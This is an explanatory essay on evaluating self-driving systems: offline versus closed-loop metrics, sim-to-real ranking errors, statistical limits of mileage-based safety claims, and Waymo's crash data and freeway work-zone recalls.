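The easiest test to run is offline, or open-loop. The controller receives recorded camera images, and a program measures how much the controller's steering or planned path differs from the human driver's. The controller never moves the car, so its errors can't build up.

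The size of an error is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If the human driver stayed in the middle lane, paths 3 m to the left and 3 m to the right have the same error, even if one leads into an empty lane and the other into a lorry. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so an average over it can hide poor behaviour in emergencies.

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) measured how well offline errors predict closed-loop driving in the CARLA simulator. They trained many variants of TransFuser, an imitation-trained network that can combine camera images with laser scans, and saved each one at several stages of training. They made more variants by randomly switching off 10 to 30 per cent of a network while it drove. The resulting 82 models drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied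 by a penalty for collisions and other violations.

| Offline measure | What it counts | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised classification error | Choosing the wrong one of left, straight or right | 0.22 |
| Thresholded relative error | Actions that differ from the human's by more than a tenth | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | All errors, with more weight where the network is unsure | 0.69 |

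The first two measures come from a 2018 study that found them the most promising, but the study used only CARLA's two simplest towns and counted only whether the car finished its route. On the harder routes, the first measure accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in driving scores and the second for 31 per cent. Both predicted the scores less well than the distance between the end of the planned path and the end of the human's.

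To compute the third measure, Aich and colleagues run the network several times on the same input, each time with different parts switched off. They multiply the error on each input $i$ by $u_i^\gamma$, where $u_i$ is the variance of the outputs for that input and $\gamma$ sets how much uncertainty matters, and then average over the recordings. The idea is that a car is most likely to get into trouble where its network is unsure. Measuring uncertainty by the disagreement between separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80.

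Even 0.80 may overstate how useful the measure is to a developer choosing between good systems. The 82 models are variants of one design, and some were deliberately impaired. It's easier to predict which of two models drives better when one is much worse. The measure also combines several errors using tuned weights, which would inflate the result if the tuning used the same 82 models.

Physical tests gave mixed support for the uncertainty-weighted error. It was the best predictor on a small robot car that faced traffic lights and moving toys indoors, but the ordinary error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better on a radio-controlled car among pedestrians outdoors.

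### Why planners trained on recordings lose performance

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) separated two causes of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores by moving planners trained in NAVSIM into a closed-loop simulator. NAVSIM is a benchmark built on real recordings in which other road users don't react.

One cause is that the simulator's images look different from the training images. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to convert the planner's internal representation of one kind of image into its representation of the other, which recovered much of the lost accuracy.

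The other cause, which Zhao and colleagues consider the main one, is that training and driving have different objectives. A planner outputs a path for the next few seconds, but the car follows only the first part before the planner makes a new one. Training scores the whole path as if the car would follow it to the end and nobody would respond. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulated drive lasted longer than the planned path. However, they include compounding error in this cause, and it would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show how much compounding error and the difference in objectives each contribute.

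The remedy converts the images, re-scores the planner's candidate paths over the planned period only, and keeps the rest of the old path unless a new one scores higher. It does not change the planner's training. The table gives closed-loop driving scores out of 100.

| Planner | IDM traffic | With the remedy | Hostile traffic | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 45.30 | 62.68 | 38.68 | 55.02 |
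| DiffusionDriveV2 | 31.94 | 53.96 | 28.17 | 47.64 |
| RAP | 60.02 | 79.07 | 51.83 | 65.94 |

These planners evidently propose better paths than the ones they choose. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road and getting further along the route. With IDM traffic, DiffusionDrive's route completion rose from 59.93 to 72.28 per cent, while its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose only from 95.41 to 96.85. DiffusionDriveV2 adds RL to DiffusionDrive, yet it scores 13 points lower in IDM traffic. RL therefore doesn't ensure good closed-loop driving when paths are scored during training in traffic that never reacts to the car.

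A closed-loop score is only a prediction of behaviour on real roads. It can change because the scoring changed, as with the loosened thresholds in *Shift & Drift*, or be high because the test is easy, as with nuPlan's Val14.

### From simulated robots to physical ones

A simulator can be right about which robot controller is best and wrong about how often it succeeds, or the reverse. Suppose four controllers have these success rates:

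| Controller | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 55% |
| C | 70% | 35% |
| D | 60% | 20% |

The correlation is high, at 0.90, but the simulator overstates success by 35 points on average and wrongly ranks A above B. One measure of ranking error takes, for each controller, the largest difference in physical success between it and any controller that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences. The difference is 5 points for both A and B and 0 for the others, so the average is 2.5 points. Choosing A instead of B would reduce physical success by only 5 points.

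The physical experiments on walking robots mostly agreed with simulation. The three training methods for the humanoid TOCABI ranked in the same order in both settings, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The attack on ANYmal's sense of orientation is better evidence, because the simulator also predicted roughly how large an error would unbalance the robot.

A benchmark on which every model scores close to 100 per cent cannot reveal large differences between them. The models $\pi_{0.5}$ and E0.5 both score close to 100 per cent on the standard simulated LIBERO tasks, but they were more than 20 points apart on a physical humanoid, even with familiar objects. The tasks and robots were different, so the comparison isn't a direct test of the simulator.

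Physical tests are noisy as well. If one controller truly succeeds 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and each gets 30 trials, the worse one will match or beat the better one about a quarter of the time. So when a simulator seems to rank two controllers wrongly, the error may be in the physical results.

### What mileage can show

Driving on real roads avoids the simulator's errors, but serious crashes are rare. If they happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing none satisfies

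$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

US roads have had roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in recent years. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher.

A single death over 271 million miles raises the bound from 1.1 to 1.75 per 100 million miles. If the fleet's true rate were half the national one, it would need about a billion miles, over which it could expect six deaths, giving a bound of 1.18.

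The calculation also assumes that future miles will resemble past ones, which is less certain when the software changes. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven over 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026 and 271 million by the end of June. A software version used for that whole quarter would have driven about 50 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, five times the national rate. Engineers usually have good reasons to expect a new version to be at least as safe as the old one, but those reasons come from other tests.

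A new city also provides too few miles to show reliably whether the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles in Atlanta with no serious-injury crashes, which the company lists as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

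Mild conditions matter because dangerous ones may make up a tiny share of the miles driven. If one mile in 1,000 involves deep water on the road, 271 million miles include only 271,000 such miles, and may include no miles with snow.

### Waymo's crash record

Injury crashes are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had about 182 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. By its estimate, human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance, or 3.77 per million miles, so its cars had 82 per cent fewer. Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 82 per cent fewer in which any airbag opened.

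The comparison works as follows:

1. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It includes crashes that were another driver's fault.
2. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.
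4. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

The last step increases the apparent benefit only slightly. Without it, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The airbag figure is 82 per cent without any such adjustment.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had these crashes 68 per cent less often than human drivers, and injury crashes 81 per cent less often. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than for humans in Phoenix and 35 per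 cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS paper, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often.

The injury results agree well, though both analyses use Waymo's mileage and crash reports. The results may not apply to other roads, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as analysts cited by Quartz point out. The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, and Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to compare its cars with sober drivers alone. Having newer cars explains little of Waymo's lower injury rate. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers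 of recent models.

Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It also combines data from all its software versions, and its cities get little or no snow. The record is strong evidence about injuries on city streets in the places and conditions where the cars have driven, but it provides no comparison for freeways.

### Closed freeway lanes

On freeways, the cars repeatedly drove into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, covers 3,871 vehicles and describes 13 entries:

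- On 11 April and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June.

The filing attributes the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Rulebooks are meant to settle such priorities in advance. New software improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it might be in a work zone. Every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June.

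Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes three cars entering an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

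Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones", as quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere, having previously allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). A second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, had no final remedy at the end of November. Waymo said the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

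People outside the company cannot tell whether a controller trained by RL caused these failures, because the vehicles combine sensors, maps, several kinds of software and remote human assistance, and the June filing lists the whole driving system as the faulty component. The incidents do show that a complete system can perform well on average and still fail in an unusual condition.

It's also unclear whether the June update reduced the problem, because the recall report lists only the times cars entered closures, not how many closures they passed before and after the update.

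### How a good average and a repeated failure fit together

The 82 per cent figure and the work-zone entries describe different roads and different events. The crash comparison behind the figure leaves out freeways, and a work-zone entry that injures nobody would not count as an injury crash.

If all 13 entries in the spring had caused injuries and the comparison had included them, Waymo's total would have risen from about 182 crashes to 195, still 81 per cent fewer than the human figure. A condition that makes up a tiny part of hundreds of millions of miles barely affects the average, however badly the cars handle it. For a road worker behind the cones, the relevant figure is how often cars enter the closures they encounter.

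The failures also came in groups, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. The mileage calculation assumes that errors are independent, but cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. A fleet can drive for months without encountering a certain layout of cones and then fail to handle it seven times in a day.

Flooded lanes are another example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads the cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that sometimes made cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, because most of the violations under investigation happened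 after it.

### What developers have to show

Developers define an operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe there. Waymo describes its safety case as a demonstration that there is no "unreasonable risk". The company divides possible hazards into categories, sets acceptance criteria and assesses each new software version against those criteria before release.

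This approach deals with many unfamiliar conditions by excluding them. Work zones are harder to exclude because one can appear overnight on a road the car already uses, so the safety case has to show that the car recognises closures it has never encountered.

The rule for mileage also indicates how much testing that takes. If a car with a repaired fault passes 300 staged closures without entering one, the 95 per cent upper bound on its chance of entering one is 1 per cent per closure. The fault could therefore still return on the road, where a fleet that meets 2,000 closures a month could enter 20 of them, or more if real closures are harder to recognise than staged ones.

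California requires more evidence when a developer expands. Waymo submitted an updated passenger safety plan for a larger operating area and a new type of vehicle, and the California Public Utilities Commission approved the plan in August 2026 (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). New state rules also add stricter safety readiness criteria to the permit process, set standards for remote staff and require wider data reporting (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

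Federal reporting is less complete because companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive. IIHS could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. The IIHS researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and judge the remaining crashes individually, which they say is unsustainable as fleets grow.

California's new rules also provide for areas that driverless vehicles must leave or stay out of during a public safety incident. This protects people without relying on the car to recognise the danger, as long as somebody knows about the danger and the instruction reaches the car. The six closures that Waymo's cars entered in Phoenix in April had been planned in advance.
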